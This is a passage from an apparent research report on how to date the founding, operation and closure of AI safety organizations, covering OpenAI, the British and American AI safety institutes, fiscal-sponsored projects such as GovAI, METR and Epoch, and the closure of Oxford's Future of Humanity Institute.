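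These doubts affect most of the technical organizations that McAleese lists as founded in 2016 and 2017. The five listed for 2016 are OpenAI, Truthful AI, CHAI, Steinhardt's group and Krueger's group, and only CHAI's date looks secure. CORAL is the only one listed for 2017. If the organizations with doubtful dates began later than listed, the field grew more slowly before 2020 and faster afterward than the table shows.

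### Where the dates come from

For a company or an independent nonprofit, the most precise source is usually the company register. Delaware's stamp on OpenAI's certificate gives the time of filing to the minute, 2:22 p.m. But founders often register in one American state and work in another, and the second state's register may record only when the organization arrived there. California's register has a filing by Epoch AI (legally Epoch Artificial Intelligence, Inc.) that lists Delaware as the state where the corporation was formed. Judging by its number, the filing appears to date from 2024, two years after the founding date McAleese gives. Epoch began as a project inside another charity, and the registration date of such an organization can be years after its work started.

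Tax records take longer to appear. OpenAI applied to the IRS for charitable status on 1 September 2016 and received it on 3 November, almost eleven months after it incorporated. Advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy usually belong to a different tax category, 501(c)(4). They must notify the IRS within 60 days of forming, according to the agency's *Form 8976 Notice of Intent to Operate Under Section 501(c)(4)*. Before that rule took effect in 2016, the IRS might first learn of such a group from its annual return, nearly two years after it formed, according to the National Law Review.

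An IRS ruling date is easily mistaken for a founding date. At least one online directory of nonprofits lists the Center for AI Policy as "established in September 2023", which is the month of its IRS ruling. The same mistake would date OpenAI's founding to 2016 instead of 2015.

The annual return, Form 990, has a box for the year of formation. In its return for 2024, OpenAI (2025) entered 2015, which gives the registration year but not the month. Altman signed that return on 17 November 2025, more than ten months after the year it covers ended. The smallest groups file only a short electronic "postcard", and ProPublica's large public database of American nonprofits leaves them out, according to the notes on its *Competition & Innovation Institute* page. Anyone who relied on that database to compile founding dates would miss many organizations in their first years, when they are most likely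 to be small.

Dates in state charity registries can be even later. California requires a charity to register within thirty days of receiving its first assets, so OpenAI's form was due in early February 2016. The attorney general's office received it on 28 August 2017, almost nineteen months late. The form is still useful because it gives the date of the first assets, but the date stamped on it doesn't show when OpenAI was founded.

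Launch posts and press releases give the date of the announcement, but work can start months earlier or later. When no launch post survives, the first archived copy of the website gives a latest possible date for the announcement. The real date may be much earlier if the archive was slow to find the site. When the first staff started is the hardest date to establish, because founders' recollections are often the only source and people tend to simplify a slow start when they describe it years later.

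### Five organizations under three rules

The table below applies all three rules to five organizations. For Epoch AI and Meta's safety team, it uses McAleese's founding year in place of both the announcement date and the date work started.

| Organization | Registration | Announcement | First staff at work | Does the year change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2015 | 2015 | 2016 | Yes |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | 2023 | 2023, counting volunteers | No |
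| LawZero | Unconfirmed | 2025 | Probably 2025 | Probably not |
| Epoch AI | 2024 or earlier | 2022 | 2022 | Probably |
| Meta's safety team | 2004, as a company | 2025 | 2025 | Yes |

Two of the five definitely change year, and Epoch AI probably does too. That share is too high to apply to the whole field, because Epoch and Meta's team are included here as difficult cases. The sizes of the changes are more informative. OpenAI moves by one year, which would hardly affect McAleese's growth curve for 2010 to 2025, while Meta's team moves by 21 years. A compiler with limited time should therefore check teams inside older organizations before deciding whether a launch belongs to December or January.

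## When a government institute begins

Most government institutes for AI safety are also teams inside older organizations. Britain's began inside a ministry, and the American one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Neither has a certificate of incorporation, and sometimes no document gives the day the government formally set up the unit.

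A government institute's dates are easier to find than a nonprofit's, because governments publish a page about almost every step. The dates also tend to be further apart. A private founder can hire a few people quietly and announce the organization later, as Bengio did with LawZero. A minister usually announces first, often at a summit, and then has to secure money, choose a department to house the institute and recruit under civil service rules. The speech, the budget, the formal act, the director's appointment and the first test of an AI model can each fall in a different month.

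### The British institute

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers announced in March 2023, in an update of their foreign and defense policy. The evidence for March is a passing remark in the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the 24 April press release that announced the taskforce's funding. Later official documents omit the March announcement. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which ministers presented to Parliament in November 2023, dates the taskforce to April.

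The institute was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, after the large general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT. In April it had no chair, and safety was only part of its purpose. Most of the April press release is about spreading AI through the economy and public services, and the £100 million was for infrastructure and public procurement. Ministers named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair on 18 June, and by then safety research had become a key focus for the coming months (UK government, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). A strict compiler could reject both spring dates, on the grounds that ministers announced a technology program in the spring and made it an AI safety organization only in June.

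The organization's own progress reports also date its start to June. In the third report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) wrote on 5 February 2024 that it had been in operation for almost eight months. The first report, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 7 September, describes 11 weeks of work, and counting back from that date gives 22 June.

The taskforce's first researchers came slightly later. When Hogarth arrived, the ministry employed one person with experience of the most advanced AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had joined in April as an adviser to the minister, so April isn't the taskforce's operating date either. Hogarth recalled that he and Rajkumar began hiring for the taskforce in July. The taskforce therefore began operating in June 2023 if a chair counts as staff, or in July or August if at least one researcher has to be at work.

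Hogarth's September report also renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce. By 30 October its research staff had tripled, according to the second progress report (Hogarth, 2023).

The Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to a letter from the technology secretary to a parliamentary committee (Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). It launched on 2 November, the second day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The paper for Parliament states that the taskforce became the institute "as of today", which is the closest thing the British body has to a formal founding act. The taskforce's researchers formed the core of the institute, and Hogarth stayed on as chair. Two of the taskforce's jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up the country's AI capabilities, remained with the ministry.

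The institute's staff had been at work for about four months before Sunak announced it, so the gap between announcement and start is negative. A compiler who starts from the name "AI Safety Institute" will probably record November 2023 and miss those earlier months, though the year is 2023 either way.

The institute's founding year changes only if it is dated by its output. The team showed demonstrations at the summit, but the AI Safety Institute (2024) did not publish written summaries of them until 9 February 2024. One demonstration showed that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years. The summaries include a warning that the demonstrations were never meant as robust research. By the time the summaries came out, the institute had also begun testing companies' models before release, but it had not published the results.

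The AI Safety Institute published its first proper test results in May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, which covers five publicly available language models. The institute ran the tests in April, according to its *Fourth progress report* (2024), and had more than 30 technical researchers by the time it published the results. About 14 months passed between the first announcement and the first published results.

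Databases of government policy contain errors that the official pages don't. Digital Policy Alert's *Established AI Safety Institute* correctly describes the founding as 2 November 2023, but its timeline puts the adoption on 1 January 2023, before even the taskforce had been announced. The January date is probably a placeholder, entered when the day and month were missing. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) states that the taskforce operated from April 2023, when it had funding but no chair, and dates the institute's later change of name a month too early. These errors don't change the founding year, but a placeholder of 1 January would matter to anyone measuring gaps in months.

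### The American institute

The American institute, by contrast, had a name and a press release before it had a leader. The US Department of Commerce's *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced that the department "will establish" the institute through NIST. The text of the release is undated, but Digital Policy Alert's *Announced establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (USAISI)* dates it to 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI earlier that week, and the institute was to do some of the work the order assigned to the department.

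It is unclear when the institute was formally established. In *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, the US Department of Commerce named the institute's first leaders and wrote that it "will be established" at NIST, then two sentences later that it "was established" there. AP's *Biden Administration Names Director Of New AI Safety Institute* (2024) attributes the institute's creation to the executive order. A compiler could defend October 2023, November 2023 or some unrecorded day around the turn of the year. October, the date of the order, looks weakest because the institute continued after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

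The best available operating date is 7 February 2024, the date of AP's report and 98 days after the announcement. The new director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House. The chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, was already NIST's chief AI adviser, so some of the institute's work had probably begun inside NIST before February. Kelly and Tabassi also may not have started their new posts on the day they were named, so the true date could be a few weeks earlier or later.

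The institute added more senior staff later in 2024, according to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They included Paul Christiano as head of AI safety, who had joined the British taskforce's advisory board the year before. About a year after Biden's order, the department reported that the institute had staff and had completed a test of a new model before its release. The institute published its first test report in November 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it had evaluated jointly with its British counterpart.

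On 3 June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). (Canada's institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, also goes by CAISI, so a search for the acronym can mix up the two.) By November 2026 the center had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This one followed from Trump's campaign to make officials use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which is the subject of Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

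CAISSI was still active in late 2026, though barely so by some definitions. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A new director had been hired and fired within days in April, a replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. The center had also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August Congress began asking why. An outsider who counted only organizations with recent publications as active would eventually drop it from the list while people were still working there.

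### Seven more institutes

The table below extends the comparison to seven other governments, counting the European Union as one. "At work" is the operating date, or the official opening if the first day of work isn't known. The British and American rows are based on the documents already discussed. The other rows are provisional because they give the months in which governments announced and opened their institutes, and an opening is only a rough guide to when staff started.

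| Institute | Announced | Formally set up | At work | Gap in months | Does the year change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, from the taskforce | March 2023 | November 2023 | June 2023 | 3 | No |
| United States | November 2023 | Unclear | February 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| Japan | December 2023 | February 2024 | February 2024 | 2 | Yes |
| EU AI Office | December 2023 | February 2024 | June 2024 | 6 | Yes |
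| Canada | April 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 | 7 | No |
| South Korea | May 2024 | November 2024 | November 2024 | 6 | No |
| Singapore | May 2024 | May 2024 | 2022, as a university center | None | Depends on the rule |
| India | January 2025 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | – | – |
| Australia | November 2025 | Unconfirmed | Planned for early 2026 | – | Yes, if on schedule or later |

Six institutes have an announcement date and a later start date. The gaps between the two are 2, 3, 3, 6, 6 and 7 months, with a median of 4.5. Using July for the British taskforce would raise the median to 5, and counting Singapore as a gap of zero would lower it to 3. With so few cases, the median can't be stated much more precisely than three to five months.

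Three of the six institutes get a different founding year if the compiler uses the date they began operating instead of the date they were announced. If announcements were spread evenly over the calendar, gaps of this size would produce about two such changes (the six gaps add up to 27 months, and 27/12 is 2.25). The excess is less than one case, too small to prove anything by itself, but it has a plausible explanation. The American, Japanese and European announcements all came during the Bletchley summit in November or in the weeks after it, and governments needed until the next year to act on them.

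The choice of date has a large effect on a count of government institutes. By announcement date, the number rose from four at the end of 2023 to seven at the end of 2024 (treating Singapore's as new in 2024), an increase of 75%. By operating date, it rose from one, the British institute, to seven over the same period. Moving three institutes by one year would make little difference to a count of the whole field, which has more than a hundred organizations. But operating dates are the better measure of how quickly governments responded to ChatGPT, because an institute had nobody to test a model until it began operating.

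The three events are most clearly separate for the EU AI Office. EU negotiators agreed on the office in December 2023 as part of a deal on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's decision to create it took effect in February 2024, and its units began work in June. The office also differs from the other bodies because it enforces parts of the AI Act, whereas the paper that launched the British institute states that the institute is not a regulator and has no say over releases. A compiler who wants only research institutes might leave the office out, and the median gap for the remaining five would be 3 months.

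Australia's institute is the only one in the table that could count as a 2026 founding, and its operating date needs checking before it is counted. Two other government bodies established in 2026 don't look like AI safety organizations under the usual inclusion rules, though their names could suggest otherwise. In July the British government created an AI Taskforce at the center of government to direct AI strategy and promote growth, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. It has no connection with the 2023 taskforce except the name. In the United States, Trump formally established a Super Intelligence Force, which the White House has so far described as mainly concerned with national leadership in AI.

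### Singapore's university center and China's network

In May 2024 Singapore designated an existing research center, the Digital Trust Centre, as its AI safety institute. The center had opened at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and had staff, a budget and the university's support two years before the designation.

Both 2022 and 2024 are defensible founding years. No organization began in 2024, so the designation would not count as a birth under Eurostat's rule for businesses, which requires new jobs or other new resources. However, the center had worked on trust in technology more broadly, including privacy, and advanced AI became its official task only with the designation. Choosing 2024 is also more consistent with how a compiler should date Meta's safety team, using the year the team began rather than the year the company did. This choice assumes that the designation changed what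 people at the center did. If hiring records or publications showed that the same researchers carried on as before, 2022 would be the better date.

China's case is harder because there may be no operating date. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was announced in February 2025, around an international AI summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It can speak for its members at meetings abroad, but the MATS contractor described it as a network with no staff and almost no budget. If that is right, it has never begun operating.

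An announcement rule therefore adds CnAISDA to the stock in 2025, while an operating rule leaves it out indefinitely. The people who do safety research in its name work for its members, which have their own founding dates and employees. Listing the members is therefore a better way to represent China in a count, and listing the network as well would count the same work twice. McAleese's 10 FTEs for CnAISDA may be an attempt to credit it with some of the members' researchers, but the number can't be checked without an explanation.

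India and France chose arrangements between these two. India planned a central hub with research partners at existing institutions. France's institute, which ministers announced in January 2025, coordinates several public bodies but is not itself a legal entity. For both, a compiler should check whether at least one person has the job of running the institute. If so, that person's first day is a reasonable operating date, and the partners count toward the total only if they qualify separately.

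### Whether a new name makes a new institute

The British body has had four names and the American body three. Some of the changes were trivial. When the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023, it was clearly still the same organization. The two renamings of 2025 are harder to classify, because in each case a new government announced new priorities along with the new name.

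On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, contains evidence of both continuity and change. Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", but the announcement also introduces a team to work with the interior ministry on criminal misuse and states that the institute will not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

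That last point was a change from the institute's earlier work. A year earlier, it had published a study of biased career advice. For a teenager interested in French and history, a language model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when told the parents were affluent, and 13% of the time when told they were less affluent. Bias was also among the evaluation priorities in the 2023 paper for Parliament. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticized the renaming, citing a new partnership with the defense ministry's research laboratory as a sign that the government was turning toward military and national security uses of AI.

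Kyle answered that the old name had been misleading. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new one "better reflects" the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Hogarth, still the chair, said that security had been the focus from the start. Both had an interest in reassuring staff and partner companies, but the record mostly supports them. The institute's first published tests, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous systems and safeguards, but not bias.

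The American mandate changed more. In 2023 the institute's tasks were to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide places to test models. The 2025 list keeps testing and voluntary standards, omits authentication, and adds assessing foreign AI systems and defending American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argued that the administration had replaced a vision of AI governance centered on long-term risk and public accountability with one that puts innovation, speed and competition first. MacKenzie, by contrast, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a continuation of the institute's core mission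 under a new name.

Even if Carvao is right about the priorities, it doesn't follow that one organization closed and another opened. Of Katz and Gartner's four properties, only intentionality, the aim, clearly changed. The center stayed in NIST, so its boundary was the same, and it kept dealing with AI companies. Whether its resources carried over depends on the staff. The case for continuity would be weaker if most of them had left at the time of the renaming, but AP mentions departures without giving a number.

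Counting renamings as closures would also inflate the exit rate. By early December 2026 the British body had existed for about 3.5 years since Hogarth's appointment and the American one for about 2.8 years since Kelly's, or 6.3 organization-years together. If neither has closed, their exit rate is zero. Counting the two changes of mandate in 2025 as closures raises it to 32% a year, and counting all five changes of name raises it to 79%. The stock is two in all three cases. The higher rates would lead a reader to conclude that government institutes are extremely fragile, although both countries have had one continuously since those appointments.

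The better rule is to count one organization for as long as most of its staff and budget carry over, and to record each name and mandate, with its date, in a separate column. Readers who agree with Carvao can use that column to recompute the figures. It also keeps a move within government from looking like a founding. In July 2026, the British government broke up the ministry that had housed the institute and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, where the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page now lists it. To someone searching by ministry, this would look like one institute closing and another opening.

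If a mandate changes so much that an organization no longer does AI safety work, a compiler should remove it from the count in the year its work changed and note that it still exists, as with a nonprofit that moved to another cause. The American center still does safety work on paper, since its 2025 mandate includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Because its reports are no longer public, outsiders will find it hard to tell if that work stops.

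## Projects without a legal entity of their own

Private AI safety teams, like government institutes, often start inside another organization. One common arrangement is *fiscal sponsorship*, in which a registered charity, the *fiscal sponsor*, holds money and employs staff for a project with no legal entity of its own. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), this appeals to projects because they can receive tax-deductible grants under the sponsor's charitable status. A team can therefore hire researchers and publish papers for years before its name appears in any register.

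### How fiscal sponsorship works

In the version that lawyers call comprehensive sponsorship, the project's founders, often an informal steering committee, sign an agreement that gives the sponsor ownership and control of the project. Everyone who works on the project is then an employee, volunteer or other agent of the sponsor. Donors pay the sponsor, which keeps the money in a fund restricted to the project's purpose and usually deducts a fee. The sponsor also runs the payroll, files the tax returns and is liable if something goes wrong.

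Takagi (2016), in *Fiscal Sponsorship*, explains that the sponsor can let the founders manage the money day to day but must keep the final say over it. The founders keep the right to enforce, amend or end the agreement, and to have the sponsor transfer the project to another qualified charity. When a project leaves, the founders find a new sponsor or set up their own charity, and the old sponsor hands over the remaining money and property. The new employer hires the staff, and the researchers may continue their work without interruption.

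In another version of fiscal sponsorship, a separate person or entity owns the project and files its own taxes, while the sponsor collects donations and passes them on as grants. Such a project may have a registration date long before the sponsorship ends. According to Adler & Colvin's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship* (2012), a law firm's guide, some firms also use the term for plain bookkeeping for a client that is already a charity and makes its own decisions. The words "fiscally sponsored" on a website therefore don't prove that a team has no legal entity.

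Takagi regards a program inside a larger nonprofit as legally much the same as a project under comprehensive sponsorship, except that a sponsored project may have a right to leave. A university that hosts a project also pays the staff and holds the money, but the project must follow the university's rules on appointments and may have to leave if it breaks them.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

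The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) researches AI policy and runs fellowships. It gives its founding year as 2018, when Allan Dafoe started it within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It succeeded two earlier groups, one begun at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. GovAI is no longer part of Oxford, and the institute closed in 2024.

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford would not allow a dual appointment, and GovAI could not remain an Oxford research center without one, so its leaders chose to make it an independent nonprofit. GovAI gave other reasons, including lower administrative costs and the fact that most of its members already worked elsewhere.

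The EA Forum's community wiki page *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates GovAI's independence from Oxford to June 2021, but GovAI still had no charity of its own. In its report for 2021, GovAI described a new fiscal sponsorship with the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of the umbrella organization Effective Ventures. The trustees of Effective Ventures had authority over GovAI, whose own advisory board could make only non-binding recommendations.

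GovAI's legal entities are more recent. Companies House's *Company Overview for CENTRE FOR THE GOVERNANCE OF AI (15883729)*, an entry in the British company register, gives an incorporation date of 7 August 2024. The footer of GovAI's *Team* page identifies this company as a subsidiary of an American charity, which may have a different incorporation date. The register also classifies the subsidiary as a "non-trading company", so staff may not have moved to it that month.

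A compiler could therefore defend 2016, 2017, 2018, 2021 or 2024 as GovAI's founding year. The last two are the weakest, because the team was already working and GovAI reported that leaving Oxford had not changed its fundamental mission. Of the earlier years, 2016 is probably the best choice for the date of first work. Ben Garfinkel, who took over from Dafoe, wrote that by 2021 he had spent five years "within the organisation", which counts the Yale group as part of it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* uses 2018, the year the group adopted its present name.

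GovAI's website is an unreliable source for when the sponsorship ended. In May 2026, 21 months after the British company was formed, the site's page on conflicts of interest still described GovAI as temporarily sponsored by Effective Ventures.

### METR

METR, which tests whether AI systems have dangerous capabilities, started as a team in the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Its leader, Beth Barnes, reported to Christiano, so the team was more like an internal program than a sponsored project, although it worked mostly apart from the rest of ARC.

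In a 2022 hiring post, the Alignment Research Center described a new evaluations project, which later became METR. The project had built an interface for studying how language models might try to gain power. It had two full-time contractors and had already hosted three summer fellows and an intern, so METR's operating date is the summer of 2022 at the latest. This is consistent with METR later calling 2023 "our first full year of operation".

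The team announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC. On 4 December it took the name METR and announced that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit. McAleese dates METR to 2023, the year of this spin-out. The team was testing OpenAI's earlier models months before the release of ChatGPT, but the 2023 date makes METR look like one of the organizations that appeared after the release.

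Tax records suggest an even later date. ProPublica's entry under METR's legal name, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists only one return, for 2024. GiveRadar, a charity-data site, states in *Model Evaluation and Threat Research* that METR "was founded in 2024", two years after its work began.

The 2024 return also gives some evidence of when the staff changed employer. Six of the eleven people whose pay it lists also received money that year from a related organization, probably ARC. That money made up 22% to 40% of each person's combined salary. If their salaries were steady, they spent roughly the first three to five months of 2024 on the related organization's payroll, so the move seems to have continued into the spring, well after METR announced it.

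### Epoch AI, Apollo Research and MATS

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, both started under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, a research charity that works on several causes. McAleese dates Epoch to 2022 and Apollo to 2023, which are the best available dates for when they began work. Neither organization's registration date is certain. Epoch had a corporation by about 2024, and Apollo's registration date is best left blank until someone finds it in a company register.

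Epoch and Apollo also show why a count can't list a sponsor in place of its projects. McAleese estimated that Rethink Priorities had 5 FTEs in AI safety in 2025, compared with 25 at Epoch and 19 at Apollo. METR had 31 and ARC had 4. METR had already left ARC by then, but a list of only the original hosts would have missed most of these staff.

MATS, the training program that later commissioned the 2026 census, has operated under several legal entities. It began in the winter of 2021–22 as SERI MATS, named after the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and the Alignment Research Center still used that name in its hiring post. Its funding later went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) and AI Safety Support, a charity that has since closed, before MATS became an independent nonprofit. The exact dates of these changes need checking against grant records, but they affect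 only the legal founding date, because the program was already running in the winter of 2021–22.

### Sponsors and hosts

The organizations that house AI safety projects do so in different ways, so the numbers of projects they have housed aren't directly comparable.

Effective Ventures consists of two charities, one British and one American. Idealist's *Effective Ventures*, a listing on a jobs site, names nine projects:

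- 80,000 Hours
- BlueDot Impact
- Centre for Effective Altruism
- Centre for the Governance of AI
- EA Funds
- Forethought Foundation
- Giving What We Can
- Longview Philanthropy
- Non-Trivial

Only GovAI and BlueDot Impact are clearly AI safety organizations. The rest work on AI alongside other causes or raise money for many kinds of charity. Effective Ventures therefore housed at least two AI safety projects by a strict count, and possibly as many as nine if every organization that does some AI safety work is included.

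BERI has the largest figure, with 26 research groups listed in the MATS contractor's notes. But it specializes in helping groups at universities, where hiring and spending can be slow. Most of those groups already have a host, so they aren't 26 additional organizations without a legal entity.

GovAI had no legal entity of its own in 2020. That year, Open Philanthropy recommended a $450,000 grant to it "via the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative" (BERI), as quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, to fund visits by three researchers. A search of official records at that time could have found Oxford and BERI, but not GovAI.

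Rethink Priorities housed at least two AI safety projects, Epoch and Apollo. Ashgro specializes in sponsoring such projects, so nearly all its clients probably belong on a list of AI safety organizations. To count them over time, someone compiling the list would need copies of Ashgro's client list from several dates.

Grant records are a good way to find sponsored projects because they often name both the project and the charity that receives the money. For example, Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* records a $116,000 grant from the first half of 2023, with Effective Ventures Foundation as the receiving charity. A tax return may not show the same project, and Takagi warns that a project can become "hidden" when a sponsor combines all its projects in one return.

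Community maps, by contrast, can overcount by listing sponsors alongside the projects they host. The AISafety.com map has separate entries for Rethink Priorities, Epoch, Apollo, BERI and Ashgro. Separate entries can be right in a count of teams. Rethink Priorities does its own research, so it and Epoch were two teams even when they shared a legal entity. But counting a sponsor that only provides administration adds an organization without adding any safety research.

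Counting staff this way is riskier. Under comprehensive sponsorship, Epoch's researchers would have been employees of Rethink Priorities, so anyone who added the sponsor's total staff to the staff numbers on its projects' websites would count them twice.

### When a sponsor closes

When a sponsor closes, every project it hosts needs a new legal home that can employ its staff, take over its contracts and receive its restricted funds. Projects with foreign staff may also face immigration problems. The Alignment Research Center told applicants in its 2022 hiring post that its nonprofit status let it sponsor American work visas without the annual lottery, and a new employer might not be able to do the same.

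A project may also have to leave a sponsor that is still operating. In late 2023 Effective Ventures decided to move its projects to other legal entities and then wind down. GovAI's British company dates from 2024.

Such a move can look like a burst of foundings. Before the departures, company or charity registers would list two entities, the British and American halves of Effective Ventures. If each of the nine projects followed GovAI's example and created an American charity with a British subsidiary, the registers would eventually list eighteen new entities and two closures. This is an extreme case, since some projects might need only one entity or join another charity. But even nine new registrations would look like rapid growth to someone who didn't know that the projects had existed for years.

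Some projects may not survive the move, particularly small ones that can't afford their own accountant. Those would be real closures, probably close together. A compiler has to check each project separately rather than assume that they all ended with the sponsor or all continued.

### First work and legal dates

The most useful rule is to date a project from its team's first work and record the legal date in a second column. First work means the date when someone began the work that the later organization continued. The legal date should stay blank if no document confirms it. Recording each host's name lets later readers look for the project in that host's accounts.

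| Organization | First work | Own legal entity | Year in McAleese's tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 2016, at Yale | British company, August 2024; American parent unconfirmed | 2018 |
| METR | 2022, within ARC | Late 2023 or 2024 | 2023 |
| Epoch AI | 2022, under Rethink Priorities | 2024 or earlier | 2022 |
| Apollo Research | 2023, under Rethink Priorities | Unconfirmed | 2023 |
| MATS | 2021, as SERI MATS | Unconfirmed | 2021 |

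McAleese's founding years are much closer to the dates when work began than to the legal dates. Three of the five match the year work began, METR's is a year late, and GovAI's is two years late if its history starts at Yale. Moving METR to 2022 would raise the technical table's count of foundings for that year from 14 to 15 and lower the 2023 count from 10 to 9.

Using legal founding dates would make some of the field's growth appear later than it happened. By the dates of first work, the technical stock at the end of 2022 would be 40, counting METR. It would be 38 if METR and Epoch both entered the table in 2024. The two counts would match again by the end of 2024, so the choice of date affects the timing of the growth more than its total. Sponsored projects that nobody has found would cause a larger and more lasting error.

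The rule also treats some teams unequally. METR counts from 2022 because it later left ARC, while a similar team that stayed inside its host might never get its own row. Each new spin-out then adds an organization to earlier years, even though nobody at the time would have listed it separately. A compiler could fix this by giving a team its own row whenever it has a distinct name, a leader and a public program of work, whether or not it leaves. That would add many more teams inside companies and universities, so a compiler who isn't prepared to search for them should at least mark which rows are spin-outs. Readers could then recount those organizations from the year they separated.

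Eurostat's rule for businesses, which doesn't count spin-offs as births, works well for METR's separation because the same people continued the same work. It would work less well if a few people left a large organization to start a different line of research. Their new project would count as a founding even if, for the first year, their old employer gave them money and office space and let them operate under its legal entity.

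## When an organization ends

Closures are usually harder to date than foundings. A new organization has reason to publicize its founding because it needs staff and donors, but by the time it closes, most of its staff may have left and nobody may be updating the website. A *closure date* can mean the day an organization announces its end, the last day its staff work there, or the day its legal entity dissolves.

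Some organizations also end without failing. Their staff may move to a new company, a larger firm may buy them, or they may switch to different work. A list with a single column for closures has to record these cases the same way or leave some out.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

The best-documented closure is that of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied existential risk and other long-term questions at Oxford University. According to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 with funding for three years. It had three paid researchers besides Bostrom in its early years and about 40 staff just before the pandemic. AI became one of its main subjects around 2011.

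FHI didn't run out of money. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million. Much of the grant remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had little capacity to process new hires and in 2020 froze FHI's hiring and fundraising.

The freeze did particular damage because FHI hired people on two- or three-year contracts and offered extensions to only about 30% of them. An institute with that much turnover will shrink within a few years if it can't replace the people who leave. In a personal essay, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), Sandberg wrote that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire".

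*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, an account by the journalist Ough based largely on interviews with former staff, dates the freeze to late 2020 and adds that the institute could sometimes negotiate exceptions. By June 2022 the headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. Some of the departing staff moved with GovAI, which had been FHI's largest team, when it left the university in 2021.

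In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). One of them, Lewis Hammond, learned in March 2024 that the institute was closing when an IT worker came to ask for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

In his report, Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff had invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant paid into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. But Sandberg also faults the institute for putting too little effort into university politics, misjudging how other parts of the university would take its messages, and keeping an informal structure for too long as it grew.

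Ough found that the university had similar complaints about FHI. It considered the institute difficult to deal with, and rebuked its staff for using Gmail and for traveling without risk assessments. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's program for young researchers, resigned in a letter criticizing Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The staff later discussed appointing a chief executive, joining a college, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving Oxford altogether, but none of these plans succeeded.

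The university has never publicly explained the closure. "We regularly consider the best structures for conducting our academic research," a spokesperson told the Oxford Times, adding that the university had decided to close FHI after doing so and that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue the work. The student newspaper Cherwell received a different statement, which called the decision "difficult".

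Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason for the closure was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. The university had suspended Bostrom in 2023 while it investigated a racist email he had sent in 1996 and had since apologized for. It cleared him that August, and according to Bostrom, it said the email had nothing to do with the closure.

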